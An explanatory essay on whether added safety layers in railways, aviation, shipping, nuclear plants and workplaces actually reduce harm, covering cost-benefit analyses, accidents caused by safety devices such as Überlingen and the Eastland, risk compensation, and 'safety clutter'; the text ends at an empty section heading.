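Governments tend to act after a run of bad luck, which can make added safety layers look more effective than they are. Imagine 100 identical railway junctions that average one accident each per decade. By chance alone, about 26 of them will have two or more accidents in a given decade, averaging about 2.4 each. Suppose the railway then fits a new device at only those junctions. Even if the device does nothing, their accidents will probably fall by nearly 60 per cent in the next decade, back to an average of one each.

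Safety was also improving before most of these layers were added. Evans estimates that the rate of fatal train collisions and derailments in Britain fell by 5.5 per cent a year between 1967 and 2003. A decline of 5 per cent a year compounds to 64 per cent over two decades, so any layer a railway installs during such a period will seem to have worked, even if it had no effect.

TPWS was in place across the network by the end of 2003, and from then until early 2012 Britain had no fatal accidents of the kind that ATP would have prevented. If such accidents had previously happened about once every three years, the chance of going eight years without one would be about 7 per cent even without TPWS. If the long-term trend had already halved that rate, the chance would be about 26 per cent. The record is good evidence for TPWS, though weaker than it first appears.

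TPWS did not remove all the risk. RAIL magazine reports that the industry used its risk model to estimate the remaining danger from trains passing red signals at 0.55 deaths a year. With about four deaths in an average fatal accident, that means one such accident roughly every seven years. Engineers can check how well the layer works without waiting for an accident, by counting how often TPWS stops a train that has passed a red signal and measuring how far short of danger the train stops.

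PTC will be harder to judge from its accident record. The railroads finished installing it only in December 2020, and the FRA expected it to prevent about three deaths a year. Because a single collision can kill 25 people, several years without deaths would be only weak evidence that PTC works.

### Warnings of high ground

Terrain-warning systems in aircraft are probably a clearer success, although the same difficulties apply. After the TWA crash near Dulles in December 1974, the FAA required large airliners to carry a device that measured the aircraft's height above the ground directly below and warned the pilots if that height was shrinking too fast. The device did not detect terrain ahead, so pilots flying towards a steep slope got very little warning.

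In December 1995 an American Airlines jet on its way to Cali, Colombia, strayed off course among mountains. The ground proximity warning sounded about twelve seconds before the crash. The pilots tried to climb but did not retract the speed brakes, which are wing panels that help an aircraft descend. Of the 163 people aboard, 159 died.

Engineers were already developing a better version, which compares the aircraft's position with a stored map of the terrain and can warn the pilots up to about a minute ahead. In 2000 the FAA ordered airlines to fit such systems by 2005. Large airliners that carry them have rarely flown into the ground since. One exception was a Sukhoi Superjet that crashed on a demonstration flight in Indonesia in 2012, killing all 45 people aboard. Its captain had switched off the warnings, apparently because he thought the map was wrong.

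Over the same period, satellite navigation also made it harder to get lost, and more runways gained approaches that guide pilots down a steady slope instead of a series of steps. A simple count of accidents cannot separate the effects of these changes from the effect of the newer warning device. But investigators knew why the older device gave so little warning at Cali, and the newer one corrected that weakness. Less statistical evidence is needed when there is such a clear reason for a layer to work.

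### Double hulls

Ships allow a fairer comparison, because single-hull and double-hull tankers sailed in the same waters during the same years. US Coast Guard investigations of accidents between 2001 and 2008 suggest that double hulls reduced the average spill by 62 per cent in tanker accidents and 20 per cent in tank barge accidents. Double-hull ships also tended to be newer, so better equipment or maintenance may explain some of the difference.

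These figures concern the size of a spill once an accident has happened. PWSRCAC, a citizens' council in the part of Alaska where the Exxon Valdez ran aground, points out that a second hull does not stop a ship from running aground. It adds that spills from tankers were already declining. American spills fell between 1991 and 1995, at the very start of the planned 25-year phase-in of double hulls. The National Academies committee that studied this fall credited several changes, including greater awareness among shipowners and operators.

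Det Norske Veritas, a company that sets technical standards for ships, estimated that a double hull (a double bottom and double sides) would add 8 to 15 per cent to the cost of building a tanker. That came to $8.7 million for a tanker of 250,000 tons, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *VERITAS CITES VALUE OF DOUBLE SIDES, BOTTOMS*. Brown and Savage (1996), in *The Economics Of Double-Hulled Tankers*, compared the extra costs of building and running such ships with the spill damage they would prevent. In the most likely case, the benefits were only 20 per cent of the costs.

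Brown and Savage then assumed, as favourably as they could, that double hulls prevented all the oil spilled in collisions and groundings, and that each gallon did as much damage as a gallon from the Exxon Valdez. The benefits were still less than half the costs. The later finding of a 62 per cent reduction therefore does not overturn their conclusion, since they had already assumed 100 per cent. A stronger objection would be that a clean coast is worth more than they assumed.

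An earlier National Research Council study compared 17 tanker designs and found the double hull among the best value, as Oil & Gas Journal's *NRC* reports. That study ranked the designs against each other, so a double hull could still cost more than the oil damage it prevents. Electronic charts, which help crews avoid rocks, may have been a far cheaper way to reduce pollution.

### Cockpit doors and air marshals

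After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States strengthened cockpit doors and greatly increased the number of armed air marshals. Both are meant to stop hijackers from taking control of an airliner and crashing it into a target, so they are easier to compare than a safety layer for trains and one for tankers.

Stewart and Mueller assumed that without the new measures an attack as deadly as that of 2001 would happen once every ten years, killing 300 people a year on average. They credited checks before boarding with removing half of this risk. They divided the other half equally among the doors, the marshals, and resistance by passengers and crew, which gave each about 16.7 per cent. But marshals can stop a hijacking only if they are aboard, and Stewart and Mueller assumed they were on one flight in ten, which reduced the marshals' share to 1.67 per cent.

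| | Strengthened doors | Air marshals |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per year | $40m | $900m |
| Share of risk removed | 16.7 per cent | 1.67 per cent |
| Lives saved per year | 50 | 5 |
| Cost per life saved | $800,000 | $180m |

The equal shares and the rate of one attack every ten years are both guesses. Stewart and Mueller varied the shares but not the attack rate. The doors would cost less than $10 million per life saved as long as they removed at least 1.33 per cent of the risk. The marshals would cost $30 million per life saved even if they were the only layer that worked and never failed on the flights they took. A different attack rate would affect both layers equally, so it could not close the gap between them. Closing it would require evidence that marshals also deter attacks on the nine flights in ten that have no marshal aboard.

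Passengers who resist hijackers may be the cheapest layer. Before 2001, people expected hijackers to land and negotiate, and crews had instructions to cooperate. On September 11, passengers on the fourth aircraft knew about the other three and fought back. That change in behaviour cost the government nothing, but nobody can be sure how reliably passengers would stop hijackers who rushed the cockpit in the few seconds when a pilot opens the door.

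Stewart and Mueller (2013), in *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security*, calculated how often an attack would have to succeed without a given layer for that layer to pay for itself, so they did not have to guess how often attacks would happen. This time they counted economic damage as well as deaths. A second barrier that protects the cockpit while the door is open would pay for itself if the chance of such an attack was more than 0.5 per cent a year, or one every 200 years. For arming some pilots, there would have to be about one every 50 years. For the marshals, who by then cost $1.2 billion a year, there would have to be more than two every year. According to the Mershon Center at Ohio State University, a later book by Stewart and Mueller estimated that the marshals reduce the risk by only 0.2 per cent.

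The 2013 calculation assumes the layers fail independently, which Stewart and Mueller admit may not be true. Better screening, for example, makes it harder to bring a gun aboard, which makes a marshal more likely to win a fight. Their 2008 estimate for the doors also leaves out any deaths a locked door might cause, and 150 people died in 2015 when a Germanwings pilot locked his captain out of the cockpit. Neither problem seems large enough to reverse a difference of more than 200 to 1.

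### What the sums leave out

Supporters of expensive layers often reply that a short record undercounts rare catastrophes. A good test is how many deaths the layer would have to prevent to pay for itself. Spread evenly over twenty years at 3 per cent, PTC's costs are about $880 million a year and its safety benefits about $45 million. If preventing a death is valued at $6 million, PTC would have to prevent about 140 more deaths every year to close the gap. That is more than the number killed in five collisions like Chatsworth. In the 2000s, about 33 railway passengers and staff died each year in the United States from all causes combined.

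Passenger collisions cannot fill that gap, but releases of poisonous gas might. In 2005 nine people died when a freight train carrying hazardous chemicals crashed at Graniteville, South Carolina, in an accident that PTC could have prevented. The same accident in a large city could kill many more. If one such release every twenty years killed about 2,800 people, PTC would pay for itself. The objection is therefore reasonable for lines that carry these gases through cities, if engineers have grounds to expect releases on that scale.

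The case for positive train control (PTC) is much weaker on quiet passenger lines. Amtrak warned the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) that the cost of PTC could end services on several lightly used routes, or take money from track repairs, which dealt with a bigger danger there. The FRA rejected part of Amtrak's request but let passenger railroads operate without PTC on up to about 1,900 miles of track.

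There is less evidence than one might expect for another reply, that the public loses trust in a railway or an airline after a disaster, even if cars kill far more people. Evans describes three British research projects that asked people how they valued railway safety, and none found a case for valuing a death more highly just because it happened in a large accident. One found that people valued preventing a death on the railways about the same as on the roads, even in the aftermath of Ladbroke Grove.

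Trust matters when losing it changes what people do. If travellers switch from trains to cars after a crash, some of them will die on the roads, and a layer that keeps them on the train should be credited with preventing those deaths. The attacks of 2001 caused up to $200 billion in losses, including lost business and tourism. Analysts should count preventing such harms as they would any other benefit. Stewart and Mueller included the wider losses in 2013, and the marshals still failed the cost-benefit test. A very risk-averse government might keep them anyway, but it would need to fear hijackings much more than governments normally fear other disasters.

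The last common reply is that a layer looks expensive only because it came too late, and would have cost much less in the original design. This is often true. Strengthened cockpit doors cost $30,000 to $50,000 each to buy and install on existing aircraft, and Stewart and Mueller expected installation to cost less on new ones. Haste also raises the price. The FRA noted that the 2015 deadline for PTC would force railroads to pay overtime and compete for the same skilled workers.

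But early design reduces only the cost of fitting a layer, not the cost of running it. The FRA thought a longer timetable for PTC would bring its costs within the agency's low-cost range, but the safety benefits would still be less than a tenth of the costs. The argument doesn't strengthen the case for double hulls either, because Brown and Savage were already counting the cost of building them into new ships. It works best for layers such as cockpit doors, which need little attention once installed.

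## How can an added layer cause an accident?

A new safety layer can cause an accident by adding weight, loose parts, conflicting instructions or distracting alarms to a system, and people have died as a result. Investigators of these accidents have mostly agreed on what happened, but less often on how much the layer was to blame. Any estimate of the lives a layer saves should subtract the deaths it causes, though there are usually few or none.

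### Lifeboats on the Eastland

The Titanic sank in 1912 with lifeboats for only about half the people aboard. In March 1915 the United States passed the Seamen's Act, which required passenger ships to carry more boats and rafts. Christensen (2015) recounts in *Remembering the Eastland* that a shipping executive had warned a Senate committee about the bill in December 1913. He said the extra weight would make ships top-heavy and would probably cause one on the Great Lakes to capsize.

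The Eastland, a Great Lakes excursion steamer, was already unstable. Its builders had made it narrow and shallow so that it would be fast and could enter small harbours. After calculating its stability, they apparently shortened the design by 60 feet and added a deck, and nobody tested the finished ship. It nearly capsized in 1904. The crew steadied it by pumping water into ballast tanks in the bottom of the hull. The tanks had no gauges, so the engineers estimated the water level from how long the pumps had been running.

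The new law would not take effect until November 1915, but the owners added boats early to carry more passengers that summer. In early July they put three more lifeboats and six rafts on the top deck, and an inspector raised the limit to 2,500 passengers. The ship now had 11 lifeboats and 37 rafts, compared with six lifeboats when it was new. On 24 July a full load of passengers boarded in the Chicago River for a company picnic. The ship leaned away from the dock, righted itself twice, then rolled onto its side. Nobody had time to launch a boat, and 844 people died.

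A court-appointed commissioner concluded that the ship had been seaworthy and that its engineer had mishandled the ballast tanks. This official finding did not blame the lifeboats. The Seventh Circuit upheld it in *The Eastland* (1935) because substantial evidence supported it. The case was about whether the owners could limit the compensation they paid, so the judges had no reason to work out how much each alteration had contributed.

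According to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Eastland Disaster Killed More Passengers Than the Titanic and the Lusitania*, the historian George Hilton instead blamed a badly designed ship that safety measures introduced after the Titanic had made top-heavy. His evidence included its metacentric height, which measures how strongly a ship rights itself when it leans. A ship like the Eastland would normally have had two to four feet when fully loaded, but alterations had reduced this to four inches. At small angles the righting force is proportional to this height, so the force on the Eastland was between a twelfth and a sixth of normal.

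The two explanations are compatible, since a ship with a normal margin of stability would probably have survived some careless ballasting. The last boats and rafts weighed only 10 to 14 tons, while the concrete that the owners laid over rotting decks that spring weighed 30 to 60 tons. The limit in 1913 had been 2,000 passengers, and another 500 at 140 pounds each weigh 35 tons. The boats sat higher than most of the concrete and passengers, so each ton of them did more harm, but they probably did more damage by qualifying the ship to carry more passengers than by their own weight.

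The federal board of inquiry recommended that naval architects approve every later alteration to a ship. Within two weeks, Chicago began testing other large steamers. On one of them, workers moved 7,500 sandbags, each weighing 100 pounds, to one side of the top decks, and the ship leaned only 12 degrees. A similar test of the Eastland in early July would almost certainly have shown it was unsafe.

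### A loose plate at Fermi 1

Fermi 1 was a nuclear reactor near Detroit that used liquid sodium as coolant. Its designers worried that if the sodium stopped flowing, the fuel would melt and drip to the bottom of the reactor vessel, where a steel cone directed the sodium up towards the fuel. Late in construction, engineers covered the cone with plates of zirconium, which has a higher melting point than steel, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Meltdown Proof*.

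On 5 October 1966, radiation alarms went off while the reactor was at about 30 per cent power, and the operators shut it down. At least one plate had come loose, and the flowing sodium had carried it up against the bottom of the core. Touran (2022) reports that this blocked 97 per cent of the flow to two fuel assemblies, which partly melted. The operators had noticed odd temperatures earlier and suspected a blockage, but had not found it.

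Nobody was hurt, but the plate was more clearly to blame for this accident than the lifeboats were for the Eastland, because without it there would have been no blockage. Its benefit was also doubtful. Workers later removed the cone after deciding it had no useful safety function, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Accidents*. The plates could help only in an extremely rare accident, but they sat in the coolant every day the reactor ran. A layer like this will do more harm than good unless it is very unlikely to cause trouble in normal operation.

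### Opposite orders over Überlingen

Radar helped air traffic controllers prevent many midair collisions but not all, as the FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* notes. In August 1986 a small private aircraft strayed into restricted airspace near Los Angeles and hit an Aeroméxico airliner above the suburb of Cerritos. The controller had not noticed the small aircraft. The collision killed 82 people, including 15 on the ground. Congress responded the next year by requiring large airliners to carry TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that engineers were already developing.

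TCAS sends out a radio query about once a second, and the transponders of nearby aircraft reply. The delay before a reply gives the distance, and the reply usually contains the other aircraft's altitude. TCAS divides the distance by the speed at which the two aircraft are closing to estimate the time until they meet. Two jets eight nautical miles apart and closing at 960 knots have 30 seconds. At cruising height, the pilots hear a traffic warning about 48 seconds before the closest approach and an instruction to climb or descend about 35 seconds before it. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate so that one crew climbs and the other descends.

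On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tu-154 airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo jet were approaching each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich was handling them alone while his colleague rested. He noticed the danger late and told the Tu-154's crew to descend. At almost the same time, TCAS instructed the Tu-154's crew to climb and the 757's crew to descend.

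According to AIN's *German collision was the first of the TCAS era* (2008), the controller had no display of the TCAS instructions and repeated his first order 14 seconds after giving it. The Tu-154's crew obeyed him, while the 757's crew obeyed TCAS. About half a minute later the two aircraft collided at 34,890 feet. All 71 people aboard died, including many schoolchildren.

Either layer would probably have prevented the collision by itself. If the 757 had carried no TCAS and stayed level, the Tu-154 would have passed about 1,100 feet below it. If the controller had stayed silent, the Tu-154's crew would presumably have climbed.

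Germany's air accident bureau, the BFU, named two immediate causes of the Überlingen collision. The controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Tu-154's crew kept descending after a TCAS instruction to climb (FlightGlobal, *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*). The bureau also found that the international rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory, and that the Swiss air traffic company had tolerated single-controller night shifts for years, according to the Aviation Safety Network.

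Albright (2012) points out in *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* that American rules already required pilots to follow TCAS over a controller, but international rules did not address the question. They could have been changed before the collision, because in January 2001 two Japanese airliners with 677 people aboard had nearly collided after a trainee controller gave one crew an instruction that contradicted TCAS.

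The BFU's *Investigation Report* (2004) argued that the only acceptable procedure was for the crew to obey TCAS immediately and then tell the controller. Checking with the controller first could use up the time they needed to get clear. The International Civil Aviation Organization had already changed its procedures in November 2003, so that pilots follow TCAS even when a controller tells them to do the opposite. Once a crew reports a TCAS instruction, the controller must stop directing that aircraft until the crew reports that the conflict is over.

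Engineers also changed the software. If one crew ignores TCAS and both aircraft descend, the system should instruct the other crew to climb instead. The version in use in 2002 often failed to do this when the aircraft were at nearly the same height. Version 7.1 fixed this, and European airliners had to have it by December 2015, more than thirteen years after the collision.

### The locked cockpit door

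On 24 March 2015, the captain of a Germanwings flight from Barcelona to Düsseldorf left the cockpit. His co-pilot locked the door and set the autopilot to descend. The captain asked to come back in, then tried to break the door down. *Accident to the Airbus A320-211 registered D-AIPX and operated by Germanwings*, the report by the French investigation agency BEA, found that the door's security requirements had made it impossible to get in before the aircraft hit a mountain.

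Crew members outside can enter an emergency code that opens the door after a short delay. But anyone inside can block the code with a switch, because a hijacker might force a flight attendant to reveal it. This safeguard against hijackers kept the captain out. The pilot of a Mozambican airliner had locked out his colleague in much the same way in November 2013, killing all 33 people aboard.

The co-pilot caused the Germanwings crash, and the strengthened cockpit door removed the captain's best chance of preventing it. The death toll is large enough to matter in a cost-benefit analysis. Stewart and Mueller assumed that strengthened doors saved 50 lives a year in the United States, so the 150 deaths on the Germanwings flight equal three years of that benefit. Still, airlines around the world had been using such doors for more than a decade, and a single attack like those of September 2001 could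 kill far more people.

Three days after the crash, the European Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued a temporary recommendation to keep at least two crew members, including a pilot, in the cockpit at all times, AIN (2015) reported. When a pilot stepped out, a flight attendant would normally step in. In July a European task force decided against changing the locks immediately, because the two-person practice could reduce the risk of someone misusing them, according to Insurance Journal (2015). FlightGlobal added that the task force knew of no incident caused by letting cabin crew into the cockpit, and saw more room for improvement in pilots' medical assessments.

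The French investigators recommended neither a new lock nor a compulsory second person. According to Euronews' *Germanwings crash BEA calls for less medical secrecy for pilots* (2016), they argued that no system could stop threats from both inside and outside the cockpit. Later in 2016, EASA relaxed its advice and let airlines assess the risks and decide whether to require a second person. Germanwings' parent company, Lufthansa, dropped the practice in 2017, arguing that swapping places meant the crew had to open the door more often and for longer. A flight attendant in the cockpit might not have been able to overpower the co-pilot, but could have tried to open the door.

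### Acting on a false reading

Boeing gave the 737 MAX bigger engines than earlier 737s had and mounted them further forward, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was very high. To compensate, Boeing added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight.

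False readings from that sensor caused MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The pilots lost control of both planes, and the crashes killed 346 people. Indonesian investigators found that MCAS was vulnerable because it relied on a single sensor, and that the pilots' manuals had not described it. A self-driving car can also do harm when its software misjudges a situation, as when a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian while pulling over after a crash.

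American regulators grounded the 737 MAX for twenty months. The revised software compares the two sensors and switches MCAS off if they disagree by more than 5.5 degrees. It also limits MCAS to one activation each time the sensors detect a high angle, and ensures that pilots can always counteract it by pulling on the control column. When the two sensors disagree, the software cannot identify which sensor is wrong, so the cross-check makes MCAS unavailable more often. This is acceptable because pilots can fly the aircraft safely without it.

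### Too many alarms at Milford Haven

On 24 July 1994, a lightning storm disrupted production at the Texaco refinery near Milford Haven in Wales. For hours the operators tried to keep part of the plant running. One valve was stuck shut, although the control system showed it as open, and liquid built up behind it. According to Process Engineering's *Luck helped mitigate Texaco fire*, the operators then tried to send the excess to a flare to burn off. The flare system overflowed, a corroded pipe broke, and about 20 tonnes of vapour and liquid escaped and exploded. The accident injured 26 people, and rebuilding cost about £48 million.

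Britain's workplace safety regulator, the HSE, found in *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* that, among other failings, too many alarms had made the operators' response less effective. In the last eleven minutes before the explosion, two operators faced 275 alarms, about one every two and a half seconds. Their screens also gave no overview of the process. The alarms made it harder to work out that liquid was going into a vessel and not coming out, though they did not cause the blockage or the corrosion.

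Engineers can easily cause such a flood of alarms without making an obvious mistake, because each alarm may be sensible on its own. On older control panels, an extra alarm needed its own lamp and wiring, so somebody had to justify the expense. Adding one on a computer costs almost nothing, but every alarm leaves operators with less attention for the others.

IChemE's *Milford Haven incident summary* recommends limiting the number of alarms to what an operator can monitor and writing down the correct response to each. A later guide from an engineering users' association suggests that an operator can manage up to about ten alarms in the first ten minutes after a major upset, and Milford Haven had more than twenty times as many.

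People can also stop paying attention to warnings that are usually unimportant, like the nuisance alerts in the tower at Reagan National. Approval fatigue, in which a user approves an AI agent's requests without reading them, is a similar problem.

### Do drivers with better brakes take more risks?

Even if a layer works perfectly, people may be less careful because they feel protected. *Improved safety through improved technical measures* describes a test of this in Munich in the early 1980s. Researchers randomly assigned taxi drivers to cars with or without anti-lock brakes (ABS), which keep the wheels turning during hard braking so that the driver can still steer. If the drivers had chosen for themselves, the more careful ones might have preferred ABS, which would have made the brakes look more effective than they were.

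From 1981 to 1983 the two groups had different types of crash but similar overall crash rates. In 1985 and 1986 the researchers also studied the drivers' acceleration, their behaviour and their opinions of the brakes. They identified six ways drivers compensated for ABS, such as paying less attention because they felt safer.

Taxi drivers may be more likely than most drivers to adapt in this way, because they drive all day, often in a hurry, and quickly learn what their brakes can do. In a study for the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), each volunteer drove an instrumented car for a month with ABS and a month without. NHTSA reported no significant difference in speed, following distance, lane changes or any other measure. A month may be too short for habits to change, but the result suggests that drivers do not immediately become reckless with ABS.

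Long-term accident records give a better idea of the overall effect. The table shows NHTSA's estimates of how ABS changed the number of crashes.

| Type of crash | Change with ABS | 90 per cent confidence range |
|---|---|---|
| All crashes, passenger cars | 6 per cent fewer | 4 to 8 per cent fewer |
| All crashes, light trucks and vans | 8 per cent fewer | 3 to 11 per cent fewer |
| Fatal collisions between cars and pedestrians | 13 per cent fewer | 5 to 20 per cent fewer |
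| Fatal collisions between cars and other vehicles on wet roads | 12 per cent fewer | 3 to 20 per cent fewer |
| Fatal crashes in which a car ran off the road | 9 per cent more | 3 to 15 per cent more |

Antilock brakes (ABS) prevented some crashes overall but did little to reduce deaths, because more cars ran off the road and this offset the other gains. More cars may have run off the road because a driver who swerves in panic with ABS changes direction, while a car with locked wheels would have skidded straight on. Carmakers have since added electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to keep a car from spinning. NHTSA expected ABS and stability control together to prevent a large proportion of crashes.

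A safety layer can prevent less harm than tests predict even when its users aren't careless. TRL, a British transport research organisation, found more accidents among older men and women driving cars with anti-lock brakes (ABS), even when they knew about the system. One suggested explanation was that younger men were better able to press the brake pedal hard enough.

The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American drivers had cancelled out the entire benefit of new car safety rules by taking more risks. Later research has mostly found smaller effects. In 2003, for example, Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that seat belt laws saved fewer lives than the government had claimed, but found no significant evidence that belted drivers had become more dangerous to others. The Munich result, in which the gain disappeared completely, seems unusual.

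### Why layers can interfere with each other

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that serious accidents are unavoidable in some systems. These systems are complex, meaning their parts can affect each other in ways nobody planned and operators cannot quickly understand. They are also tightly coupled, meaning one failure leads to another before anyone can intervene. Fermi 1 was one of Perrow's examples. He thought safety devices could make such systems worse by adding more parts that can interact.

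A system with *n* layers has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs of layers that might interfere with each other. Five layers make 10 pairs and ten make 45, so doubling the layers more than quadruples the pairs. Most pairs never interact, but somebody has to check each one. At Überlingen, the international rules had not dealt properly with one such pair, the controller and TCAS.

Perrow's theory is hard to test, because there is no agreed way to measure a system's complexity before an accident, and almost any accident looks complicated once investigators have reconstructed it. The political scientist Scott Sagan found a good test in the history of American nuclear weapons, which had many overlapping safeguards. *The Limits of Safety* (1993) describes how the Air Force hurriedly turned some radars towards Cuba during the missile crisis of 1962 to give extra warning of an attack. Operators at one of them loaded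 a test tape that simulated a launch from Cuba just as a satellite appeared over the horizon, and they reported an incoming missile. The added layer had therefore produced a false alarm, which the warning system corrected in time.

After the attacks of September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at nuclear plants. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, explained how this could backfire in three ways:

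- **Common-mode error**, a form of common-cause failure, can occur when an extra guard creates a danger to the whole plant. If each guard has a 1 in 1,000 chance of secretly working with terrorists, the chance that at least one does is about 1 per cent with ten guards and 5 per cent with fifty.
- **Social shirking** means that each guard may be less alert because the others are watching.
- **Overcompensation** means that people may take more risks because they believe the extra guards have made the plant safer.

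Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated adding guards to a simple security system, and the results supported two of the three mechanisms. A simulation can show that these problems are possible, but not how often they occur in real plants. Bunn, in *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, cited interviews suggesting that related problems had occurred at some American plants after 2001. He also pointed out, as Sagan acknowledged, that extra guards may still be beneficial. These problems are a reason for managers to think carefully about how many guards they need.

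Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, argued in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997) that pressure to save money and effort tends to weaken older safety layers over time, while the layers that still work hide the damage. Each person who takes a shortcut sees no harm, because whether it leads to an accident depends on shortcuts that other people are taking elsewhere.

Suppose a plant has three independent safety layers, each of which fails once in 100 demands, so that all three fail together once in a million. If poor maintenance makes one layer fail half the time, all three fail together once in 20,000 demands. That is fifty times as often, but the plant may still run for years without an accident. Managers who judge safety by the number of accidents may not notice the problem until a second layer deteriorates as badly and the rate reaches once in 400.

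### Can organisations avoid these accidents?

In the 1980s a group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, studied organisations that ran dangerous systems with very few accidents. These included US Navy aircraft carriers, where jets land on a short, crowded deck and the sailors are often young and soon leave for other jobs. Perrow's theory suggests that accidents there should be far more common than they are. The researchers found that several people watched each landing, even a junior sailor could stop one by reporting a hazard, and crews trained constantly and discussed their mistakes. The overlapping checks helped because people practised using them together.

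This is good evidence that organisations can manage many layers, but the Berkeley group had chosen organisations already known for their reliability. A navy can also afford more training and spare staff than most companies. Zurich's night shift lacked these advantages when the Überlingen collision happened. One controller was working alone, and part of the system that should have warned him of the conflict was off for maintenance. A second controller might have noticed the danger before TCAS became involved.

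Most of the harmful interactions in these cases were avoidable. The shipping executive had warned of one danger, and the near-collision over Japan had revealed another. Boeing could have compared both sensors from the start, as it did later. These are design or management errors, which can be explained without Perrow's claim that some accidents are inevitable. The cases are also weak evidence of how often added layers do harm, because people remember the ones that went wrong and not, for example, the many ships that took on extra lifeboats after the Titanic without capsizing.

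These errors all reflect a tendency to ask whether a new layer will work and forget to ask what else it will change. After Milford Haven, IChemE advised carrying out a formal hazard analysis of every plant modification, even an emergency one. Applying the same rule to safety measures would probably have revealed the danger of the added weight on the Eastland and the plates at Fermi 1.

Such an analysis cannot remove every conflict. If a pilot can always open the cockpit door from outside, a hijacker can force a pilot to open it. The analysis also cannot prevent the gradual decay that Rasmussen described, because the decay starts after the engineers have approved the change. To find it, somebody has to keep testing each layer separately, including layers that have not had to stop an accident for years.

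## Why are old layers rarely removed, and when can they be?

Railways keep old signals partly because some trains still need them. But organisations also keep forms, signatures and briefings long after anyone can say what they prevent. Removing one takes time and risks blame, and it is often hard to tell a useless layer from one that hasn't been needed lately.

### Safety clutter

In 2018 Drew Rae, David Provan, David Weber and Sidney Dekker named this problem "safety clutter". They meant the procedures, documents, roles and activities that build up in the name of safety without making the actual work any safer. Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues, in *Safety clutter*, list the three ways in which the 2018 paper explained the build-up:

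- **Duplication** means carrying out several activities that serve the same purpose, when the extra ones add nothing.
- **Generalisation** means applying a rule where it doesn't belong, such as making office staff follow the protocols for dangerous field work.
- **Over-specification** means adding so much detail that a simple precaution becomes a bureaucratic burden.

An accident or an outside demand often prompts managers to add safety measures, but they rarely have an occasion to remove any. According to myosh's *How organisations accumulate safety clutter and how to reduce it*, none of the organisations in the research demanded evidence before adding an activity. However, they typically wanted strong evidence that an activity did not work before removing it, as ecoPortal's *Streamlining Health and Safety* explains.

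Duplication is the hardest of the three to judge because it can look just like useful redundancy. Rae argues in GetPodcast's *What is safety clutter* that when two activities perform the same function, "at least one out of the two is going to be unnecessary". That is true of two checks that always miss the same errors, but not of two that miss different ones. Telling redundancy from clutter therefore requires finding out which errors only one check catches.

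### What builders call clutter

Raheemy and his colleagues, most of them at the University of Colorado, published their study of the construction industry in June 2026. They held three day-long discussions with 29 safety professionals, who had 544 years of combined experience. One researcher also spent about 200 hours on 11 building sites, following 26 people through their shifts and asking what each safety task was for. The team identified eleven types of safety clutter, in four groups.

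| Family | Types | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Excessive | Overcomplicated, overdone, repetitive | An online hazard form that takes 45 minutes, with many steps that don't apply |
| Irrelevant | Misguided, misplaced, dead-end | A dozen near-miss reports a week, too many for the recipient to read |
| Inaccessible | Unreachable, noisy, buried | Lessons learned, filed in quarterly documents that are hard to search |
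| Invalid | Incorrect, obsolete | Induction training about work the site no longer does |

The first three families are "conditional" clutter, which a company can fix by redesigning the activity. Only the last is "pure" clutter, which stays useless however well people carry it out. The labels apply to parts of an activity, so a briefing can be valuable even if a form that goes with it is a waste of time. The team found that much of the clutter began as a sensible response to a real problem. After a serious accident, for example, companies often imposed new requirements on crews who did not face the same danger.

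The study did not measure whether any activity prevents injuries, or how common each type of clutter is. It relies on the judgement of workers, who can notice wasted time more easily than an accident that didn't happen. An electrician who said that none of his paperwork kept him safe may be right, but he would probably say the same about a form that prevented one death every fifty years.

### Why adding is easier

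Old layers may stay in place partly because people don't think of removing things. Gabrielle Adams, Benjamin Converse and two colleagues reported eight experiments on this tendency in *Nature* in 2021. In one, participants had to strengthen a Lego structure so that its roof could support a heavy brick above a toy figure. The roof rested on a single block at one corner. Participants would earn a dollar, minus ten cents for each piece they added. The best solution was to remove the block and let the roof sit flat on the structure below, but only 41 per cent of participants did so. When the instructions also mentioned that removing pieces was free, 61 per cent did.

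The researchers also found that when an incoming university president asked for ideas for improving the university, only 11 per cent of the suggestions involved getting rid of something.

A reminder of this kind would not be enough on a building site. The workers in the Colorado study easily thought of things to remove, but they had no power to remove them. Their managers have good reasons to be careful. If a manager drops a check and somebody then dies, investigators and lawyers will want to know why, whereas nobody is likely to ask about the hours wasted by keeping it.

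Lim, Lingard and colleagues interviewed 18 people from Australian contractors, clients, regulators, unions and other bodies for *Decluttering Safety* (2025). One contractor faced four or five external auditors a year, each with a different view of what the contractor's safety system should contain. An employers' representative described written work methods that had grown to between 60 and 90 pages. Nobody read them, so companies had added a short card on which workers assessed the risks again, but had kept the long document.

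It is also hard to see what a layer has prevented. Suppose a layer halves the rate of a type of accident, from one every ten years to one every twenty. A company that removes the layer still has a 61 per cent chance of going five years without such an accident, compared with 78 per cent if it keeps the layer. Five years without an accident are therefore weak evidence about whether removing the layer was a mistake.

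### A test for adding

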